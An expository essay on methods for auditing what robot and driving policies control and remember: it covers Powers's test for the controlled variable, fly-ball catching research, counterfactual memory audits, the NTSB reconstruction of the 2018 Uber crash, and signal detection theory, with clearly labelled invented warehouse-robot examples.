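The equations don't yet explain why the bar and the handle correlate so weakly, since they still make $o$ exactly proportional to $q$. Powers's data suggest that participants kept moving the handle as long as they saw an error. If so, the size of the error determined how fast the handle moved, not where it was, and over a long run a fluctuating position has almost no correlation with its own rate of change. Any unsteadiness in the hand would weaken the correlation further.

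The strong correlation between disturbance and action can also mislead. When Powers changed the program so that equal movements of the handle no longer had equal effects on the bar, participants changed their movements to compensate, and most noticed no difference. The correlation had reflected how the apparatus worked rather than how the person did. Similarly, if a robot keeps a constant speed on ramps, a graph of its motor power against the slope mostly reflects the properties of the ramps and motors.

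### The test for the controlled variable

Powers's remedy is to disturb the suspected variable and see whether the system resists.

1. Guess what the system controls and define it as a measurable quantity.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change this quantity if nothing resisted, and calculate how much the quantity would then vary.
3. Measure how much it actually varies. If it varies much less than expected, something is resisting the disturbance.
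4. Check that the system's own actions are doing the resisting.
5. Stop the system from sensing the quantity. If the system was controlling it, it should now vary freely.
6. Repeat the test with rival definitions, and keep the one that the system holds steadiest.

For the third step, the psychologist Richard Marken uses a *stability factor*:

$$S = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{obs}}}{V_{\text{exp}}}$$

$V_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed variance of the quantity and $V_{\text{exp}}$ is the variance expected without control. $S$ is close to 1 if the system controls the quantity well and close to 0 if it doesn't control it. Powers's measure has the opposite sign, with typical values of −4 to −9 for a controlled bar.

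The fourth step is necessary because a quantity can stay steady even when the system isn't controlling it. A heavy crate, for example, hardly moves when somebody leans on it. Repeatedly reaching the same end isn't enough to show control either. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* uses William James's comparison of iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. A card between the filings and the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way round a wall.

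In another of Powers's experiments, the screen showed four bars, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved the first and third bars one way and the other two the opposite way. Participants chose one bar and held it steady while the other three wandered. They could see all four bars, but only the chosen one passed the test. When Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, it began to wander too, while covering any of the others made no difference. He then asked participants to hold something else about the display steady. Some kept two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, so an experimenter who tested only the position of each bar would have concluded that these participants controlled nothing.

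### Area or perimeter

Rival definitions of what a system holds steady can be hard to separate. In a computer demonstration by Marken, a rectangle keeps changing in height, and the participant adjusts its width to keep it the same "size" as a circle. "Size" could mean the rectangle's area or its perimeter. If the participant keeps the area constant, the width is inversely proportional to the height, and a graph of width against height is a curve. If they keep the perimeter constant, the width falls by exactly as much as the height rises, and the graph is a straight line.

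Suppose that somebody holds the area at exactly 100 square centimetres.

| Height | Width | Perimeter | Perimeter if the width had stayed at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 12.5 cm | 41 cm | 36 cm |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| 12.5 cm | 8 cm | 41 cm | 45 cm |

The stability factor is 1 for the area and 0.98 for the perimeter, even though the person isn't controlling the perimeter. With real, slightly unsteady movements, the two might be impossible to tell apart. If the heights are 5, 10 and 20 cm instead, the factor for the perimeter falls to 0.86. An auditor therefore can't identify the controlled variable from a high score until they have found a disturbance large enough to distinguish it from the other candidates.

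### Following a worker

Suppose the invented warehouse robot also follows workers and stays 2 m behind them. It may hold the distance steady, perhaps using its laser, or it may keep the worker the same size in its camera image. For a worker 0.5 m wide, the visual angle at 2 m is about $0.5/2 = 0.25$ radians. When the worker speeds up, both the distance and the angle start to change, and a robot that corrects either one also corrects the other, so we can't tell from ordinary following which one it holds steady.

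Changing the worker's apparent width can show whether the robot controls its distance from the worker or the worker's visual angle. The auditor has the worker wear a light frame with fold-out panels on their back. If the robot controls distance, unfolding the panels should not change how far away it stays. If it controls the visual angle, it should settle where the width divided by the distance is 0.25.

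| Width of the panels | Predicted distance if it controls distance | Predicted distance if it controls image size | Observed distance (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.75 m | 2 m | 3 m | 2.9 m |
| 1.0 m | 2 m | 4 m | 3.8 m |

If the robot had stayed at 2 m, the angle would have risen from 0.25 to 0.5 radians. In the invented results it rose only to about 0.26, which gives a stability factor above 0.99. The distance nearly doubled, although the panels did not push the robot away, so the robot evidently controls something close to image size. It would then follow a person only 0.3 m wide at about 1.2 m. The robot needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s, so if that person stopped suddenly, it would stop only 20 cm away from them even if it reacted instantly.

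A constant distance of 2 m would have been harder to interpret. The panels leave the worker's legs unchanged, so a robot that kept a constant angle between the two leg-shaped curves in its laser data would also have stayed at 2 m. The auditor would have to ask the worker to walk with their feet further apart.

The auditor also has to check whether the robot or the worker is keeping the gap constant. Workers who glance over their shoulders may slow down to let the robot catch up, which would keep the gap steady even if the robot did little to maintain it. To rule this out, the auditor can replace the worker with a dummy on a trolley that runs at programmed speeds. To check that the robot uses its camera, the auditor can cover the lens during a slow run. If the robot then stops following properly while its laser still works, the camera was probably supplying the controlled variable, though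 a policy that has never received a black image as input may fail for that reason alone.

### Catching a fly ball

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for decades. Researchers disagree about what guides a baseball outfielder to the place where a high ball will land.

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* attributes one account to Chodosh and colleagues, who argued that fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Their example was Willie Mays, who turned his back on a ball in the 1954 World Series, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder.

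A second account, published by Chapman in 1968, needs no prediction. Suppose that the ball comes straight towards a fielder who is already standing at the landing place. If we ignore air resistance and measure height from eye level, the ball's height at time $t$ is $y = \tfrac{g}{2}t(T-t)$, where $T$ is the total flight time and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball's horizontal speed is $v$, its remaining horizontal distance is $x = v(T-t)$. The tangent of the angle $\gamma$ at which the fielder looks up is then

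$$\tan\gamma = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

If a fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. The rise slows down if the ball will land in front of the fielder and speeds up if it will land behind. A fielder who runs forwards or backwards to keep the rate constant will reach the right place at the right time. Psychologists call this *optical acceleration cancellation*. A later version also covers balls hit to one side, which the fielder catches by keeping the ball's horizontal direction nearly constant as well.

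The third account is the *linear optical trajectory*, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image moves in a straight line.

*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers ran in a way that kept optical acceleration close to zero. This fits the second account but doesn't rule out the first. By the derivation above, a fielder who predicted the landing place and arrived early would also see the tangent rise at a constant rate while waiting there.

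*Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) tested the accounts against each other by disturbing the ball's flight. According to Brown University (2010), eight baseball and four softball players from university teams wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square to catch virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible trajectories. On these trajectories, a fielder who relied on a prediction from the start of the flight should run to the wrong place, while one who cancels optical acceleration should keep adjusting to the ball's actual path. The researchers recorded the positions of the players' heads and gloves and found that the players moved as optical acceleration cancellation predicts.

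Real balls occasionally create this kind of disturbance. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high balls whose spin speeds up their horizontal motion after the highest point, so their paths can contain loops. Professional fielders waver back and forth under these balls. We would expect this if a normally reliable optical strategy were misleading them, but a fielder who predicted an ordinary flight path would presumably have trouble too.

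Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, reopened the question by changing gravity. Their predictive fielder doesn't make a single forecast and then run. It keeps updating an estimate of the remaining flight time, which at the start of the flight is

$$T_c = \frac{2s\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the ball's real diameter, $\theta$ is its visual angle and $\dot\gamma$ is the rate at which the angle of elevation grows. Under normal gravity, this model and optical acceleration cancellation predict almost the same runs, so the researchers argue that Fink and colleagues' experiment couldn't have told them apart. But if gravity is stronger than the fielder assumes, the estimated time is too long.

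The researchers analysed 11 people who tried to intercept virtual footballs with gravity at normal strength, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. The predictive model reproduced how the paths changed with gravity, but the cancellation model did not, even when the researchers let more of its settings vary. The predictive model fitted best when its assumed gravity was a mixture of 19% Earth's gravity and 81% simulated gravity.

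This is good evidence that prediction played some part, but the task may have encouraged participants to predict. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, the participants had only about 3 m to cover, and nobody told them how well they had done. An outfielder who runs much further with the ball in view might rely less on prediction. The cancellation model still accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in running velocity, against 98% for the predictive model.

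The test by Fink and colleagues supported one candidate only over the rivals that predicted different behaviour under the disturbance it used, and a different disturbance introduced a new rival. An auditor's conclusion that a robot controls image size is likewise supported only over the rivals that the auditor's disturbances could distinguish, and another disturbance could introduce a new one.

### A dispute about the theory behind the test

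Powers's test is part of *perceptual control theory*, his theory that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to internally set values. Its supporters have their own explanation of how people catch a fly ball. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes a model by Marken that controls the ball's velocity on the retina and its sideways displacement, without predicting its path.

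In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, Andrew Wilson (2016), an ecological psychologist in Gibson's tradition, accepts that behaviour depends on closed-loop control. But he objects that perceptual control theory doesn't explain what information is available in a given task, so he thinks its supporters can choose whatever variable makes their model fit.

His main example is an experiment in which people turned two flags in a coordinated pattern, even though this required uncoordinated hand movements. Marken's model reproduced the coordination, but not the well-known effect in which people moving the flags in opposite phase slip into symmetrical movement as they speed up. Wilson attributes this failure to the choice of variables. The model controls the angle between the flags, while he thinks people use the relative direction of the flags' movement.

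Marken replied under the article that a theory should be judged by how well it accounts for the data, and that the equations of a control loop constrain it severely. He also doubted that Wilson's preferred model could reproduce the flag experiment at all. Wilson answered that he had run similar experiments and that the model explained them. On fly balls, Marken claimed that his model had done better than both optical strategies with data from people chasing toy helicopters, which fly very irregularly. Warren Mansell, another supporter, argued that no general theory can specify the information in every task.

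Wilson's objection identifies a gap for an auditor, because Powers's test can reject a bad guess but doesn't suggest good ones. The auditor still needs a list of cues based on the site and the training data. However, the auditor doesn't need to accept the rest of the theory. An experiment can show whether a robot resists changes in image size even if not all human behaviour is the control of perception.

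Engineers have also used the theory to design robots. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, built a controller for a two-wheeled Lego robot that has to balance. It kept the robot's tilt to within about 2 degrees, while a standard controller let it swing by about 5, though the researchers tuned both by hand and acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. Because they chose the controlled variables themselves, an auditor could use a robot like theirs to rehearse the test before applying it to a learned policy, where the controlled variables have to be discovered. If the auditor's version of the test couldn't find the variables that the designers had built in, nobody should trust its results on a learned policy.

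### When the test fails or is too dangerous to run

Some behaviour doesn't involve control. If the warehouse robot makes an emergency stop when a person appears and then waits, it isn't correcting for a disturbance, so a cue conflict is a better test. Even during following, the decision to start or give up may depend on something other than the controlled variable. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people don't judge whether they can catch a ball by cancelling optical acceleration, although that strategy is the leading account of how they run to catch one.

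The speed of the disturbance also matters. Powers kept his below about 0.2 cycles per second, so that people had time to respond. A robot that carries out a chunk of 50 actions before processing a new image can't resist a change that comes and goes within the chunk. The stability factor for a fast disturbance could then be close to zero even if the robot controls the variable well over longer periods.

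The factor can also be low because the target changes. Powers asked participants to move a bar in a slow rhythm, which they kept up despite random disturbances. The bar's position varied a great deal even though they were controlling it. Likewise, a robot may leave a longer gap at higher speeds. The auditor could then test the gap divided by the speed, or repeat a route with and without a disturbance and compare the runs at each point.

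Powers's participants had a single handle and could control only one aspect of the display at a time. A robot with separate control of speed and steering can hold two quantities steady at once, such as its distance behind a worker and its position to one side. It may also combine cues. If doubling the width of the panels moved the robot back from 2 m to 3 m, instead of to 4 m, it might be using both image size and laser distance. The auditor would then disturb each cue separately. A system may also use different methods in different circumstances. Aguado and López-Moliner discuss a model by Belousov and colleagues in which a simulated catcher switches to prediction when it has little time to observe the ball. A result from long, well-lit aisles may therefore not apply at a blind corner.

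The most informative disturbance may be too dangerous to apply near a person. If the image-size hypothesis is right, a narrower panel will bring the robot closer to the worker and a wider one will make it back away, so the auditor can start with the wider panels. For the narrower panels, the auditor can replace the worker with a dummy on a trolley or change the width of the figure in a simulated camera image.

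Sometimes ordinary activity disturbs a system enough to show what it holds steady. Mansell and Carey describe work by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell, who filmed rats and cockroaches trying to steal food from one another. Frame-by-frame analysis showed that the animal with the food varied its movements to keep a minimum distance from the robber. Workers who change pace or turn into side aisles disturb a following robot similarly, but they change both its distance from them and its image of them at the same time. Comparing workers of different widths could help show which of the two the robot holds steady, without a staged test.

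## Testing whether it keeps track of what is out of view

A worker who steps behind a pallet stack disappears from the hypothetical warehouse robot's camera images and laser readings. If the robot then moves slowly, it may be using a memory of the worker. But it may instead slow down at every pallet stack, or not yet have sped up after braking a moment earlier. Tests that put a person or a vest in front of the sensors can't distinguish between these explanations.

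*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and found that about 30% of road users at any given moment were out of range or hidden from the sensors. SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, scored 0 at detecting these hidden road users. The usual scoring encourages this, because it counts a prediction of a hidden road user as a false alarm. Training SparseDrive on labels that included hidden road users raised its score only to 0.021 out of 1. Adding a component that carries earlier detections forward had no effect when the labels left hidden road users out. A full system with both the component and the expanded labels scored 0.249. The researchers had to reconstruct the hidden positions from what came before and after, so their benchmark doesn't cover someone who suddenly turns round behind a lorry.

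### Slowing for the hiding place

A vehicle can slow down in the right place without any information about the person hidden there. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a vehicle, and paired each with a control scene that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. Before extra training, a driving model called LAW had a collision-free rate of 0.967, but it also braked unnecessarily throughout the control scenes and hardly moved forward in them.

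Extra training raised the collision-free rate of another model, ReCogDrive, from 0.390 to 0.765. Most of the gain came from slowing down before reaching the parked vehicle. Its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. Slowing down early is useful caution, but it isn't memory of the pedestrian, who had not been visible earlier.

The distinction between memory and caution also matters in accidents. According to NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Memory could have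 made the car slow earlier only if its sensors had detected the child before the SUV blocked their view. Otherwise, only caution about the SUV or the school could have done so.

A system can also be cautious because of where it is. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving model's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same location. The model scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, a driving benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the original model with cameras and 72.9 for one with neither. Its only current inputs were its own speed, acceleration and driving command, but it drove more conservatively where traffic was usually dense. Removing the cameras lowered performance much more on two other benchmarks. A warehouse robot might likewise slow down at a usually busy packing station even when nobody has been there all day.

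### Failing to find a hidden ball

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of hidden things *object permanence*. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic test of it from research on infants. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, one over a ball. The mugs then drop, hiding the ball, and the robot arm has to lift the mug covering it. In 1,000 simulated scenes, five policies had success rates between 0% and 0.3%.

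Guru and colleagues blame the policies' inability to handle past observations. They may be right, but the scores can't show it. A policy that had no memory but could lift a mug would succeed about half the time by choosing at random, so these policies must also have failed for some other reason, such as not grasping a mug at all. Recording which mug the gripper approached would be more informative.

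Some policies keep no record of earlier observations. *3D-Anchored Lookahead Planning for Persistent Robotic Scene Memory via World-Model-Based MCTS* (2026) reports that a policy using only the current image succeeded on 0.6% of steps that required memory, compared with 65% for a system that kept a three-dimensional record of the scene. An auditor should find out which kind of policy a robot has before testing its memory.

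### Moving a memory from one agent to another

If a policy does store the past, an experimenter can transfer what it has stored. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. They reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, but almost never without memory. Their performance improved as their memory was lengthened, up to about 1,000 steps.

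The researchers then gave a second agent the memory that the first had built on its way to the goal. The second agent's paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest possible route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent's. It took shortcuts and did equally well in the opposite direction. However, the researchers had trained the second agent to start with such a memory, and it beat similar agents given an empty memory by only 13 percentage points. The rest of the 22-point gain presumably came from that training.

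A separate program could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the first agent's memory. The plan overlapped with the real one by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for a plan reconstructed from an untrained network's memory. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera. They suspect those agents had easier ways to solve the task, so a robot with a good sensor may be less likely to learn to remember.

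A useful memory should change a robot's behaviour in the right direction. *Chameleon* (2026) tested this in a robot arm that had to choose its next subgoal when the current view didn't give it enough information to do so. When the researchers replaced the relevant stored trace with one from another episode, the arm's choice matched the new trace 87% of the time.

### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

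*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) introduces a stricter test, the *Counterfactual Memory Audit*. In one of its tasks, Put Back, a robot arm takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the current image doesn't show which is correct.

1. Produce two histories that differ in the relevant fact, here the tray that the block came from. Both must be *lawful*, which means that the task's ordinary movements produce them and the policy updates its memory in the normal way.
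2. Bring both histories to the same present. Everything that the policy receives apart from its memory must be identical, including the images, joint positions, instruction, recent actions and clocks. The researchers exclude any pair that fails this check, and they never choose pairs by how the policy behaved.
3. Run the policy once with each memory, using the same random seed both times, so that chance can't make the two actions differ.
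4. Save both actions and score each in two *worlds*, one for each tray that the block might have come from. The policy receives no information about these worlds.

The recent actions and joint positions match, so a difference can't arise merely from one arm already moving towards a tray. The auditor can then use the scores to answer four questions.

- *Sensitivity*: does a different memory change the action?
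- *Choice*: does the action favour the tray that the memory indicates?
- *Value*: does the block make more progress towards the right tray with the matching memory than with the other one?
- *Reliability*: is the choice correct for both memories in a pair, with every random seed?

Choice has a summary score called *signed faithfulness*. Let $A_{pmr}$ be the action for pair $p$, memory $m$ and seed $r$. Let $Y_w(A)$ be $+1$ if the action selects the right tray in world $w$, $-1$ if it selects the other and 0 if it is ambiguous. Then

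$$F = \mathbb{E}_{p,r}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y_0(A_{p0r}) + Y_1(A_{p1r})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{p,r}$ is the average over pairs and seeds. A policy that always uses its memory correctly scores 1. One that heads for the same tray whatever its memory contains is right with one memory and wrong with the other, so it scores 0.

### Changed actions and unchanged choices

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to Mem-0, a policy with a bank of stored observations. In ordinary runs, it had completed Put Back 20 times out of 20 and a second task, Swap, 19 times out of 20. In Swap, the arm swaps the positions of two identical blocks using three trays. The researchers audited a decision late in the task, when the arm has lifted a block and must choose an empty tray.

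| | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which memory changed the action | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct-choice rate | 0.729 | 0.5 |
| Signed faithfulness | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

In later Swap, changing the memory altered the arm's path in every pair, by slightly more than in Put Back, but the arm chose the same tray with either memory. Its correct-choice rate of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean it was guessing. An auditor who measured only whether memory changed the action would have reached the same conclusion about both tasks.

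In Put Back, the arm chose correctly in about 73% of decisions, and the two choice scores together imply that about 20% were wrong and 7% ambiguous. Each pair had six decisions, three seeds for each of two memories. If errors had been independent, about 10 of the 64 pairs would have had six correct decisions ($0.729^6 \approx 0.15$). The actual number was 20, because the errors were concentrated. The arm chose correctly only 11.5% of the time when the correct tray was in one position, and 86.5% to 97.9% of the time for the other three, so the 73% average doesn't describe its accuracy for any position. The researchers didn't vary the position on its own, so they can't say whether it caused the failures.

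Memories also differ in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the route the arm took. In a control with 48 pairs, Zhang and colleagues had the arm reach the same final situation by either of two mirror-image detours. The correct-choice rates were 0.753 and 0.757, and the detour's effects stayed within margins set in advance. The control rules out a response to those detours, but not to other irrelevant details of the past.

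### When an early test shows nothing

The audit scores only the next chunk of actions, which may be too early to show a memory's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced memories during ordinary runs of Put Back and let the runs continue. They tested Mem-0 and another policy, BridgeVLA++, in 48 runs each per condition. When they rebuilt each policy's own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 runs and Mem-0 in 47. When they used a history from another run that indicated the opposite tray, neither policy ever succeeded, and the arm went to the tray indicated by the new history in every run. In a separate set of Mem-0 runs, clearing the memory redirected the arm far less often, so the content of the new history mattered as well as the disruption.

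In one group of these experiments, every readout soon after the replacement was ambiguous, but all 24 runs under each history later went to the tray that the history indicated. When the researchers intervened later in the task, 21 of 24 readouts already matched the history. If they had taken only the early readouts, they might have concluded that the policy wasn't using its memory.

The later-Swap result applies only to that decision in the states the researchers constructed, and memory can still matter elsewhere in Swap. When the researchers wiped Mem-0's memory partway through the task, it succeeded in 6 of 36 runs, compared with 26 of 36 without interference. Restoring one 4,096-byte component raised the number of successes to 20.

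### Running the audit on real arms

Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 on a real two-armed robot for Put Back and for Repick, in which the robot has to select the object it saw being lifted earlier. They ran each task 32 times, with four runs for each of eight pairs of histories. The robot selected the right target in six runs of Put Back and eight of Repick, and it never got all four runs of a pair right. It selected nothing in more than half the runs, so poor control as well as poor memory may have lowered the scores. In Put Back, it completed the movement in nine runs but put the block in the wrong place in five of them.

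Changing the random seed moved the joints by 0.0674 radians on average, almost nine times as much as swapping the memory, which moved them by 0.0076 radians. Without a shared seed, the researchers could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of memory. Even with a shared seed, repeated runs on the real robot didn't always go in the same direction, although the software reproduced the saved actions exactly. An auditor therefore also needs repeated runs with the same history, to measure how much the robot's behaviour varies on its own.

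Hiding part of a scene may also fail to make a policy rely more on its memory. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied Octo, a robot policy that receives the current camera image and the previous one. They replaced the internal signals from the previous image and measured how much the action changed. The effect grew significantly when the current image was completely black, but not when only part of it was hidden or when it was blurred. A shelf that hides a person leaves the rest of the image intact, so Octo might not rely more on the earlier image when it would help most. Another policy, CronusVLA, relied less on the past when the current image was black.

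### A test for the warehouse robot

The auditor of the invented robot can stage two histories with a pallet stack beside an aisle. A supervisor holds the robot still, facing the stack. In the first history, a worker walks behind the stack and doesn't reappear. In the second, the worker comes out again and leaves through a door in full view. In both, the robot sets off five seconds after the worker was last visible, so it can't tell the histories apart by how recently it saw somebody.

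In the first history, the worker has left by a back exit that the robot's sensors can't reach. Nobody is in danger, and no shadow or protruding foot can make the present scene differ between the two histories. Slowing down is still the right response, because the robot's sensors received no evidence that the worker had gone.

If the manufacturer provides access to the robot's memory, the auditor can save the memory after each history and run the policy with each saved memory on the same sensor readings. Without that access, small differences in light or position will remain between the runs. These are invented results for 30 pairs of runs.

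| History | Robot slowed at the stack |
|---|---|
| Worker went behind the stack and didn't reappear | 24 of 30 |
| Worker left in full view | 21 of 30 |

An auditor who ran only the first history would find that the robot slowed 80% of the time and might credit its memory. But it slowed nearly as often after the worker had left. If slowing is right after the first history and driving on is right after the second, then

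$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{24-6}{30} + \frac{9-21}{30}\right] = 0.1$$

The robot hardly distinguishes between the two histories. It may be slowing for the stack, or for anyone it has seen recently. Further runs with no worker at all would help tell these explanations apart.

Signed faithfulness treats a needless stop and a failure to slow as equally bad, so it doesn't measure safety. A robot that slowed at the stack every time would score 0 but would protect anybody behind the stack. If it had learned to slow only for pallet stacks, it might still hit someone who stepped behind a parked forklift. The auditor should report the 6 failures to slow separately and repeat the test with other hiding places.

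How long the worker has been out of view also matters. If the policy receives only the last eight images, taken a quarter of a second apart, they span 1.75 seconds, so it has no record of a worker who disappeared five seconds ago unless it stores information in some other way. The auditor can vary the delay from one second to a minute and record the robot's speed both when it sets off and when it reaches the stack, since a memory may affect its speed only later in the run.

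## Explaining why a system did not react

In the invented vest test, the warehouse robot failed to slow in 36 of 50 runs with an employee in ordinary clothes. It may not have detected the employee, or it may have detected them and then lost track of them, predicted that they would step aside, or given too little weight to avoiding a collision. These faults look the same to someone standing in the aisle, but they need different repairs.

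### From the person to the brakes

Seven things have to go right before a robot brakes for somebody.

| Step | How it can fail | Record that rules out a failure | Test if there is no such record |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | A rack hides the person | Measurements of the site show a clear line from sensor to person | Move the person into the open |
| Sensed | There is too little light, or the laser passes overhead | The raw image or laser data contain a visible trace of the person | Add light or reduce the distance |
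| Detected | The software registers nothing there | The log lists an object at the person's position | Give the person a vest |
| Tracked over time | The software loses the object or treats it as a new one | The log follows one object without a break | Keep the person in view throughout |
| Predicted | The software expects the person to be elsewhere | The predicted path crosses the robot's path | Put a stationary dummy in the robot's path |
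| Weighed in the decision | The software ranks driving on above braking | The log contains a command to brake | Make stopping less costly |
| Carried out | The brakes respond late or not at all | The measured speed falls after the command | Send a stop command directly |

The quickest way to find the fault is to check the records backwards, starting with the brakes. If the log contains a timely command to brake for the person but the speed didn't fall, the fault lies in the brakes. If it contains no braking command but shows that the person's predicted path crossed the robot's, the fault lies in the decision.

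An end-to-end policy has no list of objects or predicted paths, so it leaves records only for the first two steps and the last two. For the steps in between, the auditor has to look inside the network or use the tests in the last column, each of which makes one step easier. If the robot then starts to react, that step was probably part of the problem, but making one step easier can also compensate for a fault in another. For example, a vest might produce a signal strong enough to make a robot brake even if its braking threshold is far too high.

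### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

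Herzberg becomes visible in the car's forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before the impact. Between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph. An observer with only the video and the speeds would probably have inferred that darkness hid her until it was too late, and that the car then began to brake for her.

Both inferences would have been wrong. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction. The log records what happened between the detection and the impact.

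| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
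| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it didn't combine the successive positions that would have shown Herzberg moving steadily across the road. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian.

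The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. So the last moment for a controlled stop was about 2.1 seconds before the impact, or slightly earlier if the brakes took time to respond. At that moment, the software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane. The car had detected her in time to stop, but tracking and prediction had failed.

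The decision step then delayed and weakened the response. When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. It did not warn her that it was doing this. Even after that second, its design allowed full braking only if this could prevent the collision entirely, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

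Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. That system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but the results suggest that the crash could plausibly have been avoided. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, so the estimate fits the diagnosis, though it comes from Uber itself.

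### Poor detection or a high threshold

Uber suppressed emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Every system that acts on uncertain evidence has to balance false alarms against misses. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to tell whether a system misses people because its evidence is poor or because it requires too much evidence before it acts.

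Suppose that each scene gives the robot some amount of evidence $x$ that a person is present, and that the robot stops if $x$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The evidence varies from scene to scene. In empty scenes it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in scenes with a person it follows a bell curve of the same width with mean $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). The larger $d'$ is, the better the robot's evidence separates people from empty scenes. If $H$ is the share of people the robot stops for and $F$ is the share of empty scenes in which it stops, then

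$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \lambda = -z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$, $z(0.16) \approx -1$ and $z(0.023) \approx -2$. Three invented robots show why an auditor needs both rates.

| Robot | Stops for people | Stops in empty scenes | $d'$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 2 |
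| C | 50% | 16% | 1 | 1 |

B and C both miss half of all people. B's evidence is as good as A's, so lowering its threshold to 1 would make it stop for 84% of people, though it would also stop needlessly more often. C would have to lower its threshold to 0 to reach 84%, and would then stop in half of all empty scenes, so it needs better sensors or training. An auditor who tested the robots only with people present couldn't tell B from C.

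If the manufacturer provides a sensitivity setting, the auditor can repeat the runs at several settings. A change that affects only the threshold raises or lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and leaves $d'$ about the same. Better lighting, by contrast, should increase $d'$.

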